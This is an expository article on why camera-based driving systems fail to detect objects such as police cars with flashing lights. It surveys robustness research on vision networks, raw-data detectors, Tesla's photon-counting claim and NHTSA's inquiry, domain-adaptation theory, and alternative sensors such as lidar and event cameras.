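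People and networks did about equally well when only the colours were altered. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better with blur and noise. Under heavy noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle. The damaged pictures evidently still held information that these networks could not use.

The researchers then trained versions of ResNet-50 on damaged pictures from the start. A network trained on one kind of damage did much better than people on pictures with that damage, so people had not used all the information in the pictures either.

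Networks that learned to handle one kind of damage did not handle other kinds well. Uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on one was close to guessing on the other. Even training on eight kinds of picture at once did not help with the noise that the researchers had left out. These networks got 11% to 14% of pictures with that noise right. Guessing would get about 6% right, and a network trained on that noise got above 70%.

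The specialist's score means that the Bayes error was below 30%. The broadly trained networks were wrong at least 86% of the time, so at least 56 percentage points of their error were in excess of the Bayes error. The network explanation is clearly right for these pictures.

On the road, the noise in a night image depends on the sensor, the gain and the temperature. A detector may therefore be given images with noise it was not trained on and perform far worse, even if no information has been lost. The General Motors study of aperture and gain did not test this.

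Three years later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 collections of altered pictures. This time the best models matched or beat people on most of the collections. People still did better on five, including blurred pictures and silhouettes. The largest gains came from training on more pictures, up to 940 million, rather than from newer designs. People again saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds and might have scored higher with longer to look.

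The 2021 study also compared which pictures people and models got wrong, using a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 95% of the time, they will agree on about 90.5% of pictures by chance, and κ measures agreement beyond that level. It is 0 for judges whose mistakes are unrelated and 1 for judges who fail on exactly the same pictures.

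The overlap between people's mistakes and the networks' mistakes helps show whether damaged pictures still contain the object, although the researchers measured it for a different purpose. If damage had made some pictures unreadable and left the others clear, people and networks would mostly have failed on the same ones. Their mistakes overlapped much less than that. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a review, reports that even the best of these networks were only about half as consistent with people as people were with each other. Many pictures that the networks got wrong must therefore have been readable.

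Networks, by contrast, mostly made the same mistakes, even when their designs were very different. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned the same shortcuts from similar training pictures. So if ten detectors all miss a police car in the same frame, that is poor evidence that the camera failed to record it.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring the split directly. Models trained on huge collections from the web have already seen blur and noise, so the researchers invented six stranger kinds of damage. One rebuilds a picture from small tiles, each a different picture similar in colour to the part it replaces. Another brightens and darkens alternate squares in a chessboard pattern. To check that the damaged pictures still contained the information needed to recognise the object, the researchers further trained a large network on about 336,000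 pictures damaged in the same ways.

| Damage | Right before extra training | Right after | Error that must have been excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% | 35.4 points |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 42.4 points |
| Shifted, recoloured strips | 69.8% | 96.8% | 27.0 points |
| Bright and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% | 9.6 points |
| Geometric shapes on top | 64.4% | 89.8% | 25.4 points |
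| Stickers on top | 24.6% | 67.4% | 42.8 points |

For every kind of damage, more than half of the original error was excess. Extra training removed about four fifths of the errors on the bright and dark squares, the damage most like a lighting problem. The retrained network still got about a third of the pictures with stickers wrong. Some of those it got wrong may have lost the object altogether, but the experiment cannot show how many, because a better network might have recognized more of them.

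Li and colleagues warn that the retrained network probably relied on cues that people would not use, such as the background. This does not affect the arithmetic, because a background that reliably appears with dogs is information about whether the answer is "dog". But it matters a good deal for driving, because a detector has to locate the car, and the night-time street around an erased car does not reveal its position. Image-classification scores may therefore overstate how much of the object survives.

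The study also had 19 people look at the damaged pictures for up to 2.5 seconds each. The best model did about as well as the best person on three kinds of damage and much better on the other three. The newest models in the test date from 2024, so the models' advantage has probably grown since. People are still useful judges of whether a picture contains enough information to identify an object, but their failure to identify it no longer means the information is missing.

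All of these researchers degraded good photographs by computer. A test for driving would use real failures and compare people watching the road with people watching the camera's recording. If people watching the road notice the police car but people watching the recording do not, the camera probably lost it. If people watching the recording also notice it but the detector does not, the fault lies after the recording. Comparing a driver with a driver-assistance system does not separate these two causes.

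### Detectors fed raw data

A person at a screen sees the finished picture, so the screen test cannot show whether information was lost in the sensor or in the image processor. Finding out requires the raw data. An ordinary picture has 256 brightness levels per colour, while a 12-bit raw file has 4,096 and a 24-bit one has nearly 17 million. By the data processing inequality, the raw file contains at least as much information about the road as any picture made from it.

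*ILLRAW* (2026), a detection method, takes raw data as input for this reason, and describes itself as most promising in high-contrast scenes, darkness and bad weather. Earlier methods often tuned the image processor to suit the detector, or first converted the raw data into an ordinary picture. *ILLRAW* instead adds a small adapter in front of a standard detector. It argues that conversion teaches the system to produce a good picture, which is a different goal from finding objects.

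More information does not guarantee better detection. *SimROD* (2025) lists little training data, sensor noise and a lopsided spread of brightness as obstacles. On a linear scale, a lamp takes up nearly the whole range and everything else is near zero. *SimROD* deals with this mainly through a gamma curve, which raises each reading to a power and has only four adjustable numbers for the whole picture. If the lamp reads 1 and the door 0.0004, raising both to the power of 0.25 leaves the lamp at 1 and brings the door up to 0.14, a gap that a network can handle much more easily. *SimROD* reports better results than more complicated methods.

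A gamma curve is reversible if the computer keeps enough decimal places, so it neither adds nor removes information. Any improvement it brings must come from recorded information that the detector wasn't using before. The same is true of the gains in *RAWild* (2026). *RAWild* compares several detectors given the same raw data in different forms. On a test set made from LOD, a collection of low-light photographs, plain raw data scored 0.531 for mAP50 and Dr.RAW, which adapts the data, scored 0.592. On a set made from another collection, PASCALRAW, both scored about 0.89. Adapting the data helped on the harder set, although the sensor had recorded nothing extra.

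Another difficulty is that most detectors are first trained on ordinary pictures. *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (2024) argues that this limits what they can get from raw data, and that too few raw images exist for detectors to learn well from scratch. If a detector using raw data does no better than one using ordinary pictures, the pictures may have lost nothing useful, or the detector using raw data may have had worse training.

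A win for the raw-fed detector is also ambiguous. The processor may have discarded useful detail, or it may have kept that detail in a form that is harder for the picture-fed detector to use. Either could explain the gain that Onzon and colleagues got by bypassing the usual merging of exposures. To find out which, a researcher would have to keep improving the picture-fed detector and see whether the gap closes.

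### Measuring the information in a recording

Comparing judges gives only upper bounds on the Bayes error. Estimating how much information the recording contains about the answer could give a lower bound. A yes-or-no question with even odds takes 1 bit to settle. If the recording supplies only half a bit, Fano's inequality shows that the Bayes error is at least 11%, so no network can have a lower error rate. A companion result shows that the Bayes error is at most 25%.

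Pinkard, Kabuli and colleagues (2024), in *Information-driven design of imaging systems*, developed a way to estimate information from a camera's recordings alone. They start from

I(N; R) = H(R) − H(R | N)

N is the image that the lens would form without noise, and R is the noisy recording. H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. Recordings vary both because scenes differ and because of noise, so subtracting the variation due to noise leaves the variation due to the scenes.

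To estimate H(R), the researchers train a probability model on small patches from many recordings and measure how well it predicts new patches. Easily predicted patches have low entropy. No model predicts perfectly, so this estimate tends to be too high, and the best of several models is the one that gives the lowest estimate. The noise term comes from measurements of the sensor. The method doesn't need labels, a detector or a perfect reference picture.

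Suppose a camera must tell one point of light from two dimmer ones close together. A driver faces a similar task when judging whether a distant vehicle's lights belong to a motorcycle or a car. If the recording holds 1 bit of information about which is present, the best method is always right, and with 0 bits it can only guess. A sharp but noisy recording can hold less information than a blurrier one with little noise, so resolution or noise alone is a poor guide to which camera is better.

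The researchers then tried the method on colour filters for cameras, radio telescopes, cameras without lenses, and microscopes. Recordings with more information generally gave better results when they were processed. If this held for driving, a carmaker could compare sensors without training a detector for each one.

The method counts information about everything in view, so a sharp recording of trees and asphalt may contain millions of bits and nothing about the police car. Pinkard and colleagues had this problem when they used lensless cameras to sort objects into ten classes. The recordings held about 100 times as much information as perfect sorting would need, but the total did not predict which camera would sort best. Calculating a floor for the police car would require estimating the information about the car alone, which would take many labelled recordings of the same kind of scene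 with and without a car. The study also included no driving cameras.

### Tesla's "direct photon counting"

Tesla says it found and removed a large loss of information in the image processor. On an April 2025 investor call, an analyst asked how a camera-based system would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that glare does not blind the cameras, according to the transcript in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He said that the usual image processing washes the picture out and adds noise, and that Tesla bypasses it with "direct photon counting". As a result, he said, the car can drive "pretty much straight at the sun", see in what looks like total darkness, and see in fog probably slightly better than the average person.

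Some laboratory sensors register photons one at a time, but Musk's description does not require such a sensor. Dividing an ordinary sensor's raw reading by the exposure time and gain gives an estimate of how much light arrived, unless the pixel is saturated. "Photon counting" most likely means feeding such raw readings to the network. Musk also said on the call that the cars due to drive themselves in Austin were the same Model Ys that Tesla was already building, which fits a change in software better than a new sensor.

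Bypassing the processor could plausibly help with moderate glare. Suppose scattered sunlight raises the brightness of a car's door to 2,000 in a 12-bit recording and that of the road beside it to 2,020. Scaling these values linearly to 8 bits turns them into 125 and 126, and tone mapping that compresses bright areas could make them equal. The network would then receive a difference of one brightness step or none, instead of the 20 in the raw data. Noise would blur the raw difference in any single pixel, but a network can average over the whole door.

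The same change cannot help where the sun has saturated the sensor. If both patches read 4,095, the highest value, the raw data shows no difference between them, and neither does the picture. The change also cannot remove the random noise that scattered light adds, or restore light that fog scatters away before it reaches the lens. The mechanism supports a claim that Tesla has reduced the effect of glare. Removing the effect entirely would also require a sensor with enough dynamic range to capture the sun and the road together, and a lens and windscreen that scatter very little light.

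If Musk is right, much of the loss from glare occurs between the sensor and the network, in the term B(Z) − B(R). That would partly support the camera explanation, which counts processing as part of capture, but the fix would be new software rather than a better lens or sensor. Tesla would also have to train its network on raw data, so the fix would involve both capture and the network.

The evidence for the claim is not public. Tesla presented the method to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in July 2025. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) says the presentation includes data points captured in low visibility, and argues that releasing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The existence of test data is some reason to take the claim seriously, but outsiders cannot check how the tests compared raw data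 with ordinary pictures, how strong the glare was, or how many false alarms the system raised.

NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026), the agency's summary of its investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

On 2 July, NHTSA sent the company *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency asked for a technical description of photon counting (including how far it reduces or eliminates glare), a list of the hardware and software versions that use it, and every test of it in reduced visibility. It also asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Comparing those distances with and without photon counting would show how much the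 processor had been reducing them.

For each crash under investigation, NHTSA asked whether the car had photon counting at the time and whether it would have improved detection. Tesla could answer the second question convincingly only if the car had saved its raw readings. Processed video may already have lost the detail that photon counting is meant to preserve, and running the new software on that video would not recover it.

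## Whether broader training removes the weakness or theory forbids it

When a recording still shows the police car, a better network could in principle find it. Some people doubt that anyone can train such a network, and they often describe the obstacle as a "fundamental limit" of machine learning. That phrase can stand for three different claims:

- No learner, however clever, could do better with the information it receives.
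- Today's training methods cannot do better, even with the right pictures.
- Today's collections of pictures lack what a network would need to learn.

A carmaker's response would depend on why the system fails. If no learner could do better, the company would have to change the sensors or keep the system switched off in such conditions. If the training methods are inadequate, it would need new research. If the training data is inadequate, it could film more examples, such as police cars. Mathematical theorems bear mainly on the first possibility, while the other two have to be tested by experiment.

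### A ceiling on the error in new conditions

The best-known theoretical result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a model h that learns from one set of conditions, the source S, and then works in another, the target T. For yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car ahead?", and leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples,

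error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The divergence d measures how much the two sets of conditions differ, relative to the family of models under consideration. Any two models in the family disagree on some fraction of source pictures and some fraction of target pictures, and d is twice the largest gap between those fractions across all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single model in the family can achieve.

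As an invented example, suppose a detector is wrong on 2% of ordinary road pictures, and the rate at which any two models disagree changes by at most 25 percentage points when flashing lamps appear. The best joint model is wrong on 1% of ordinary pictures and 4% of flashing ones, so λ, the sum of the two, is 5 points. The detector's error on flashing pictures is then at most 2 + 25 + 5 = 32%. It could still be 2%, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

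For large networks, the ceiling is usually too high to be useful. If the family contains two networks that agree on every ordinary picture and disagree on every flashing one, half of d is 100 points. The ceiling is then at least 100%, which no error rate can exceed.

Under the formula, a camera that made flashing scenes look more like ordinary ones could help by reducing d. Training on labelled pictures of flashing lamps would also help. If these pictures get a weight α and ordinary pictures get the rest, the weighted error differs from the error on flashing pictures by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ). In the example, a weight of 0.9 reduces the maximum difference from 30 points to 3. But putting a heavy weight on a small number of pictures makes the result depend more on chance.

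### Why no learner has a guarantee

A better algorithm might exceed this ceiling by learning from unlabelled pictures of the new conditions, which a fleet of cars can record cheaply. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that such pictures are not enough to guarantee success.

One of their examples uses points on a line. The odd-numbered points are training examples with the answer 0, and the even-numbered points are test examples with the answer 1. The models are cut-offs, which answer 1 below some point and 0 above it. The two sets are so thoroughly interleaved that the divergence between them is tiny. No point has two different answers, so this is a pure covariate shift. Yet the cut-off that fits the training points is wrong on nearly all the test points.

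The general proof compares two possible worlds that look identical to the learner. For example, cars in two countries might collect the same labelled daytime pictures and the same unlabelled night pictures of a blue glow above the road. In one country every glow belongs to a police car, while in the other every glow is a reflection with nothing beneath it. An algorithm given these pictures produces the same model in both countries. Because the correct answers are opposite, the model's error rates on the glows in the two countries add up to 100%, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

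The theorem shows that the algorithm fails in at least one hypothetical country, but not that real roads are like the roads there. It also applies only to learners with no labelled examples from the new conditions. A few labelled pictures of blue glows would show which country the cars were in. A network that had already learned from captioned web pictures that blue lamps usually sit on vehicles would also have an advantage, because the proof assumes a learner without such knowledge. Ben-David and colleagues themselves write that adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines.

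Their paper does contain a warning for engineers who use one popular technique, which gives extra weight to the training examples that most resemble the new conditions, as a carmaker might do with its darkest pictures. In one constructed case, this reduces the error from about 100% to nearly zero, but in another that looks the same to the learner, it does the reverse.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. But in some settings nearly all of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the new conditions, so the amount of expensive labelling stays manageable.

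### Whether every network has a blind spot nearby

Another theorem that people cite concerns adversarial examples, pictures with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give the wrong answer. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat a picture as a point in a cube with one dimension for each pixel value, scaled from 0 to 1. Take a random picture from a class to which the network assigns at most half of the cube. The chance that the network either gets this picture wrong already, or would get it wrong after some change of length ε or less, is at least

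1 − U × e^(−2πε²) ÷ (2πε)

U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over every possible picture, most of which look like television static.

The result follows from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that when a region fills less than half of such a space, most of its points lie so close to the edge that a tiny change moves them outside it. The paper also describes later proofs of a similar result for models that make some errors, again under assumptions about how the data are spread.

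With U = 1 and ε = 1, the chance is at least 99.97%. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of length 1, spread evenly, alters each value by less than one brightness step out of 255. This would be alarming if real photographs resembled static, but they do not. If a class instead keeps every value within half of its range and is spread evenly there, U is 2 to the power of 150,528, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129. Spread evenly, a change that large alters each value by about a third of the full brightness range.

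How easily a network can be fooled depends on how spread out the pictures are. Shafahi and colleagues compared enlarged handwritten digits with small colour photographs of objects. Both sets had ten classes and about 3,100 values per picture, but the network for photographs was far easier to fool. The researchers also proved that enlarging the digits does not change the underlying limit, as long as the allowed change grows in proportion. By the same reasoning, a camera that only recorded each patch with more identical pixels would not make its network inherently easier to fool.

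None of this shows that a flashing lamp must defeat a detector. The theorem concerns the worst change within a certain distance but does not identify that change, so an attacker would have to search for it, whereas nobody designed a police car's lamp to fool a particular network. The theorem also applies to any fixed way of labelling pictures, including a person's, so it cannot explain why people would recognise a car that a network misses. Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and how one measures a small change. They add that the theorem could fail to apply to a system able to answer "don't know", although an attacker could then alter pictures to produce that answer.

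### How accuracy on new pictures follows ordinary accuracy

Theory therefore leaves room for large improvements, but experiments have to show whether training achieves them. In 2020 the outlook was poor. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. It distinguished pictures altered by computer, for example with noise, from unaltered photographs collected in a different way.

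A network can do better on new photographs simply because it is better at recognising things in general. To separate this from a special ability to handle change, the researchers defined effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on new pictures − accuracy expected from its ordinary score

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to standard networks. In one of the paper's examples, one network falls from 80% on ordinary pictures to 75% on new ones, and another falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose standard networks that score 80% on ordinary pictures usually reach 68% on the new ones, and those that score 90% usually reach 79%. The first network then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −3, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the new pictures.

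Nearly all the networks were close to the curve. Methods that made networks resistant to computer-made damage mostly gave no extra help with new photographs. Training on larger and more varied collections sometimes did, but the gains were small. Three of the best networks trained this way were 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points above the curve, while another, trained on 300 million pictures, was 0.2 points below it. Taori and colleagues concluded that progress would probably require new algorithmic ideas.

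A year later, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 trained models, including many simpler methods that are not neural networks. After a standard rescaling, accuracy on new pictures followed ordinary accuracy in almost a straight line. The fit was 0.996 for new photographs of ImageNet's classes and 0.990 for artificial fog, where 1 is a perfect fit. Adding more training pictures of the same kind moved a model along the line but not above it.

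There were exceptions, some involving changes in how the picture was taken. One test asked models to spot tumours in tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data and used different staining and imaging procedures. Models that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals scored between 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% at the new one. Adding random noise to small pictures also broke the pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse in new conditions. A carmaker therefore can't assume that a detector with a higher test score will work better with an unfamiliar camera or lamp.

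### Where CLIP's robustness came from

The pessimism of 2020 faded in 2021, when OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text from 400 million pairs. Earlier networks typically lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a repeat of the ImageNet test with newly collected photographs, while CLIP models lost about 6.

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training pictures, their variety, the use of text during training, its use during testing, and CLIP's loss function. To isolate the role of text, they recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. A network trained on the pictures with these captions was no more robust than one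 trained on the same pictures with ordinary labels. In another experiment, they dropped the language model and obtained similar results by searching the captions for class names. They concluded that the variety of the training pictures was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

This finding supports the claim that earlier collections were inadequate. But CLIP may have either learned to handle unfamiliar pictures or seen similar ones in its huge training collection. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using black-and-white sketches. CLIP recognised about 35% of the sketches with no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those with a near-copy there.

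The researchers then removed every training picture that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet picture did, 8.3 million of about 201 million, and retrained CLIP from scratch. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, would score about 14%. Near-copies therefore accounted for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

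Removing the closest matches had left millions of other drawings in the collection, so the result may not show that CLIP could cope with a new kind of picture. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) counted about 11 million clear renditions, such as drawings and paintings, after an even broader removal. They trained a classifier to find renditions and built a collection of 57 million pictures with almost none. The table compares CLIP models trained on equally large collections.

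| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random pictures from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The proportional loss was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so adding photographs did not close the gap. These models are small by 2026 standards, and nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for the largest ones. Still, the experiment is the best evidence that a varied collection helps largely because it contains the kind of picture the model is later tested on.

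The same table also contains the result most favorable to the data view. Replacing 13 million photographs more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Models that had started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score. The photographs had evidently taught them something useful about renditions, though not enough by itself.

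An equivalent experiment for driving would remove every picture of an emergency light from a large collection, train a detector on the rest, and test it on police cars with their lights flashing. Adding the pictures back in stages would show how many the detector needs.

### What newer models can and cannot handle

Newer models do much better on the older tests. *DINOv3* (2025) reports gains over its predecessor, DINOv2, of 13 points on ObjectNet's oddly placed household objects and 10 points on artistic renditions. Of the models compared, DINOv3 is also the most resistant to computer-made image damage. Vision-language models have also become much better at recognising altered familiar objects. Gains this large are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit near the scores of 2020.

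Some of the improvement may reflect familiarity, because the web pictures used to train the models already include much of the damage in the older tests, as Li and colleagues noted. The improvement is still useful, since a driver benefits equally whether the detector was trained on fog or generalizes to it. But familiarity makes the improvement a poor guide to how the model will handle something still missing from the training data.

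Some widely used models still struggle with even common changes to a picture. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta with nine everyday changes, including brightness, contrast and file compression. The models' internal descriptions of a picture generally shifted too much, which harmed tasks that relied on them. Additional training made the descriptions steadier without making them less useful, which again suggests that the weakness can be repaired.

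Robustness also varies greatly with the kind of damage. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for a CLIP model on 15 kinds of damage, both on its own and with methods that adjust its answers while it runs. The table shows some of the results for one of these methods, TDA.

| Damage | CLIP alone | CLIP with TDA |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 55.0% | 56.5% |
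| Fog | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| Snow | 32.6% | 35.1% |
| Low contrast | 17.6% | 16.3% |
| Random noise | 13.0% | 9.6% |
| Average of all 15 | 25.7% | 25.8% |

TDA helped with fog and snow but made noise and low contrast worse, so the average hardly changed. The fog and snow were computer effects added to ordinary photographs, which are much simpler than the conditions on a wet road at night. Night, snow and noise can also occur together, and a method that helps with one may do harm when another is present.

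*Robust Onion* (2026) examined detectors that can search for any object a user describes in words. Under visual distortion, their robustness depended more on the vision backbone, the network that extracts features from the picture, than on other design choices or the data used for early training. The backbone's first layers were the most sensitive to noise, and more expressive descriptions of the objects hardly helped. Asking such a detector to find "a police car with flashing lights" is therefore unlikely to compensate for features that the lamp has already disrupted.

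### Collecting every known failure

Once engineers know about a failure, they can collect examples, label them and retrain the network, so the case for broader training does not depend on networks handling things they have never seen. Cars can send back the moments when a driver braked and the system did not, which leaves the carmaker only a small share of its fleet's recordings to label. Feldman and colleagues raised Faster R-CNN's scores on flashing lights in this way, mostly with artificial lamps, and Li and colleagues repaired much of the damage from distortions they had invented themselves. On this view, the failures that people attribute to a fundamental limit are ones that engineers have not yet trained networks to handle.

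The usual reply is that the list has a long tail. A few unusual events are fairly frequent, while a vast number of others are each extremely rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10 kinds of event that a car meets once per million kilometres, 1,000 kinds that it meets once per 100 million, and 100,000 kinds that it meets once per 10 billion. Each group then accounts for 10 encounters per million kilometres. If the fleet records a distance D, the expected number of encounters with kinds it has never recorded is the sum, over all kinds, of

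rate × e^(−rate × D)

| Distance recorded by the fleet | Encounters with unrecorded kinds, per million km |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| 100 million km | 13.6 |
| 1 billion km | 9.0 |
| 10 billion km | 3.7 |

The first 100 million kilometres remove more than half of the surprises. Recording 100 times that distance still leaves about a quarter of those that remained after the first 100 million. This calculation favours the carmaker because it assumes that one recording is enough to train on and that no new kinds of vehicle, sign or lamp appear.

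It is also unfair to the carmaker, because it assumes that learning about one kind of event never helps with another. If a network that has learned to recognise overturned trucks also recognises overturned buses, the list becomes much shorter. The main disagreement is over how far this learning carries over. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on one kind of noise could do little better than chance on another kind that looked much the same to people. CLIP's results on renditions are less discouraging, since training on photographs alone gave it some ability to recognise them and reduced the number of drawings it needed.

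Engineers can also look for failures before the fleet encounters them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, used computer-made damage to predict which pictures a network would misclassify when someone photographed them again from a screen or a print. They ranked pictures the network had originally recognised correctly by its average confidence in the right answer when the pictures were damaged, treating those with the lowest confidence as the riskiest. Across 44 networks, the riskiest 20% of pictures contained 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions, whereas a random fifth would contain about 20%. Computer-made damage is a fairly good guide to which pictures need testing, even though Taori and colleagues found it a poor guide to which networks would do well on new photographs. Testing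 only the riskiest fifth would still miss a third of the screen failures and more than half of the print failures, and the method can rank only pictures that somebody already has.

The long tail is a weak excuse for failures on police cars with flashing lights. Emergency vehicles are common, every carmaker knows about the crashes, and filming a parked car with its lights on is cheap. The argument is much stronger for a truck lying on its side, or for some combination of load, weather and lighting that nobody has thought to film.

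### Telling a fixed limit from a shrinking gap

A single test score cannot show whether a weakness is permanent. Researchers would need a series of detectors, each trained on ten times as many pictures as the last, and a test on a kind of event that they had kept out of all the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error rates for two training methods develop like this:

| Training pictures | Method A | Method B |
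|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 40% |
| 10 million | 30% | 30% |
| 100 million | 25% | 22.5% |
| 1 billion | 22.5% | 16.9% |

Method A's error is approaching a floor of 20%, since its distance from that floor halves at each step. Method B's error falls by a quarter at each step and shows no floor. The two were indistinguishable after the first step, which is a good reason to distrust confident claims based on two generations of a model.

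Even a clear minimum error for method A would not show that every learner has the same limit, since method B has already gone below it. The researchers would next add labelled examples of the missing event. If the error then dropped sharply, the original training data had been inadequate. If it stayed at 20% while people looking at the same recordings were wrong only 5% of the time, the training method would probably be the cause. To show that no learner could do better, the researchers would need a lower bound on the Bayes error for those recordings, and no theorem gives one for flashing lamps. Li and colleagues say that the best possible score is an open question even for their own artificial distortions.

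A carmaker could measure the gap on the road by counting, for each new version of the network, how many times per million kilometres its cars mishandle something absent from the training data. Each count would have to cover the same mix of roads and weather. If the rate kept falling faster than the list of recorded events could explain, the network would be learning to handle things nobody had collected, whereas a fall limited to events on the list would mean the carmaker was still repairing failures one at a time.

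## Whether adding radar, lidar or other sensors removes the failures

A car whose camera software has never learned what an overturned truck looks like might still stop for one if another sensor detected something large and solid in the lane. Radar, lidar and other sensors measure something other than the colour and brightness of ordinary light, so they can work where a camera fails. But software still has to interpret their signals, and it can make mistakes there too.

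### What each sensor measures

Radar sends out radio waves and lidar sends out pulses of laser light. Both find the distance to an object from the delay of its echo:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Lidar measures distance by timing echoes of light. An echo that returns after a millionth of a second has come from 150 metres away. Lidar repeats this measurement in thousands of narrow directions to build a three-dimensional outline of the scene. Radar produces a much coarser outline but also measures how fast each object is approaching. A thermal camera records the heat that people, engines and tyres give off. Each pixel in an event camera works independently and records only changes in brightness.

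| Sensor | Camera failures it escapes | Weaknesses of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Darkness, glare, most fog and dust | Coarse outline; echoes from signs, bridges and barriers |
| Lidar | Darkness, most glare, misleading colours | Dense fog, spray and snow; cannot tell a red light from a green one |
| Thermal camera | Darkness, headlight glare | Objects as warm as their surroundings; cannot work through a windscreen |
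| Event camera | Motion blur, gaps between frames, much saturation | Very little signal from a scene that hardly changes |

Lidar is the most direct solution to the problem of the police car with flashing lights. The laser's echo from the bodywork takes the same time to return whether the lights are on or off. The software also doesn't need to recognise a police car, because hundreds of echoes from a surface two metres wide in the lane ahead are a reason to brake, whatever the object is.

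Radar works well in darkness and glare, but rain, spray and wet roads can create false echoes, according to EVKX's technical guide *Automotive Radar Sensors*. A signal that bounces off a barrier on its way back can also make an object appear in the wrong place.

### Event cameras joined to ordinary ones

An ordinary car camera takes 30 to 45 frames a second and records nothing new for 22 to 33 milliseconds between them. Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, published in *Nature*, used an event camera to fill these gaps. One of its pixels reports an event when

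p × (L_now − L_last) > C

L is the logarithm of the brightness, C is a threshold, and p is +1 for brightening and −1 for darkening. Because of the logarithm, the pixel responds to proportional changes in brightness. If C is 0.2, the brightness must rise by about 22% to trigger a brightening event, whether the pixel shows a dark door or a bright lamp. This gives event cameras a dynamic range of 120 decibels or more, well above an ordinary sensor's, according to *Analytical Review of Event-Based Camera Depth Estimation Methods and Systems*.

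In Gehrig and Scaramuzza's system, one network analyses each frame from an ordinary 20-frame-per-second camera, and another updates the detections as events arrive. The researchers measured how accuracy, in points of mAP, changed during the 50 milliseconds after a frame.

| Method | Change in mAP after 50 milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Frames only, boxes left where they were | −10.8 |
| Frames only, boxes moved along their expected paths | −6.4 |
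| Frames and events | +0.7 |

The pair of cameras responded as quickly as a camera taking 5,000 frames a second would, while producing only 4% more data than one taking 45. At the worst moment between frames, the pair was 2.6 points more accurate than the 45-frame-per-second camera.

This is a strong result for new hardware, but the improvement is mostly in timing. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 1.4 metres in 50 milliseconds. That distance could matter a lot if a pedestrian ran out from behind a van, but it would hardly matter if the car were approaching a police car that had been in view for several seconds.

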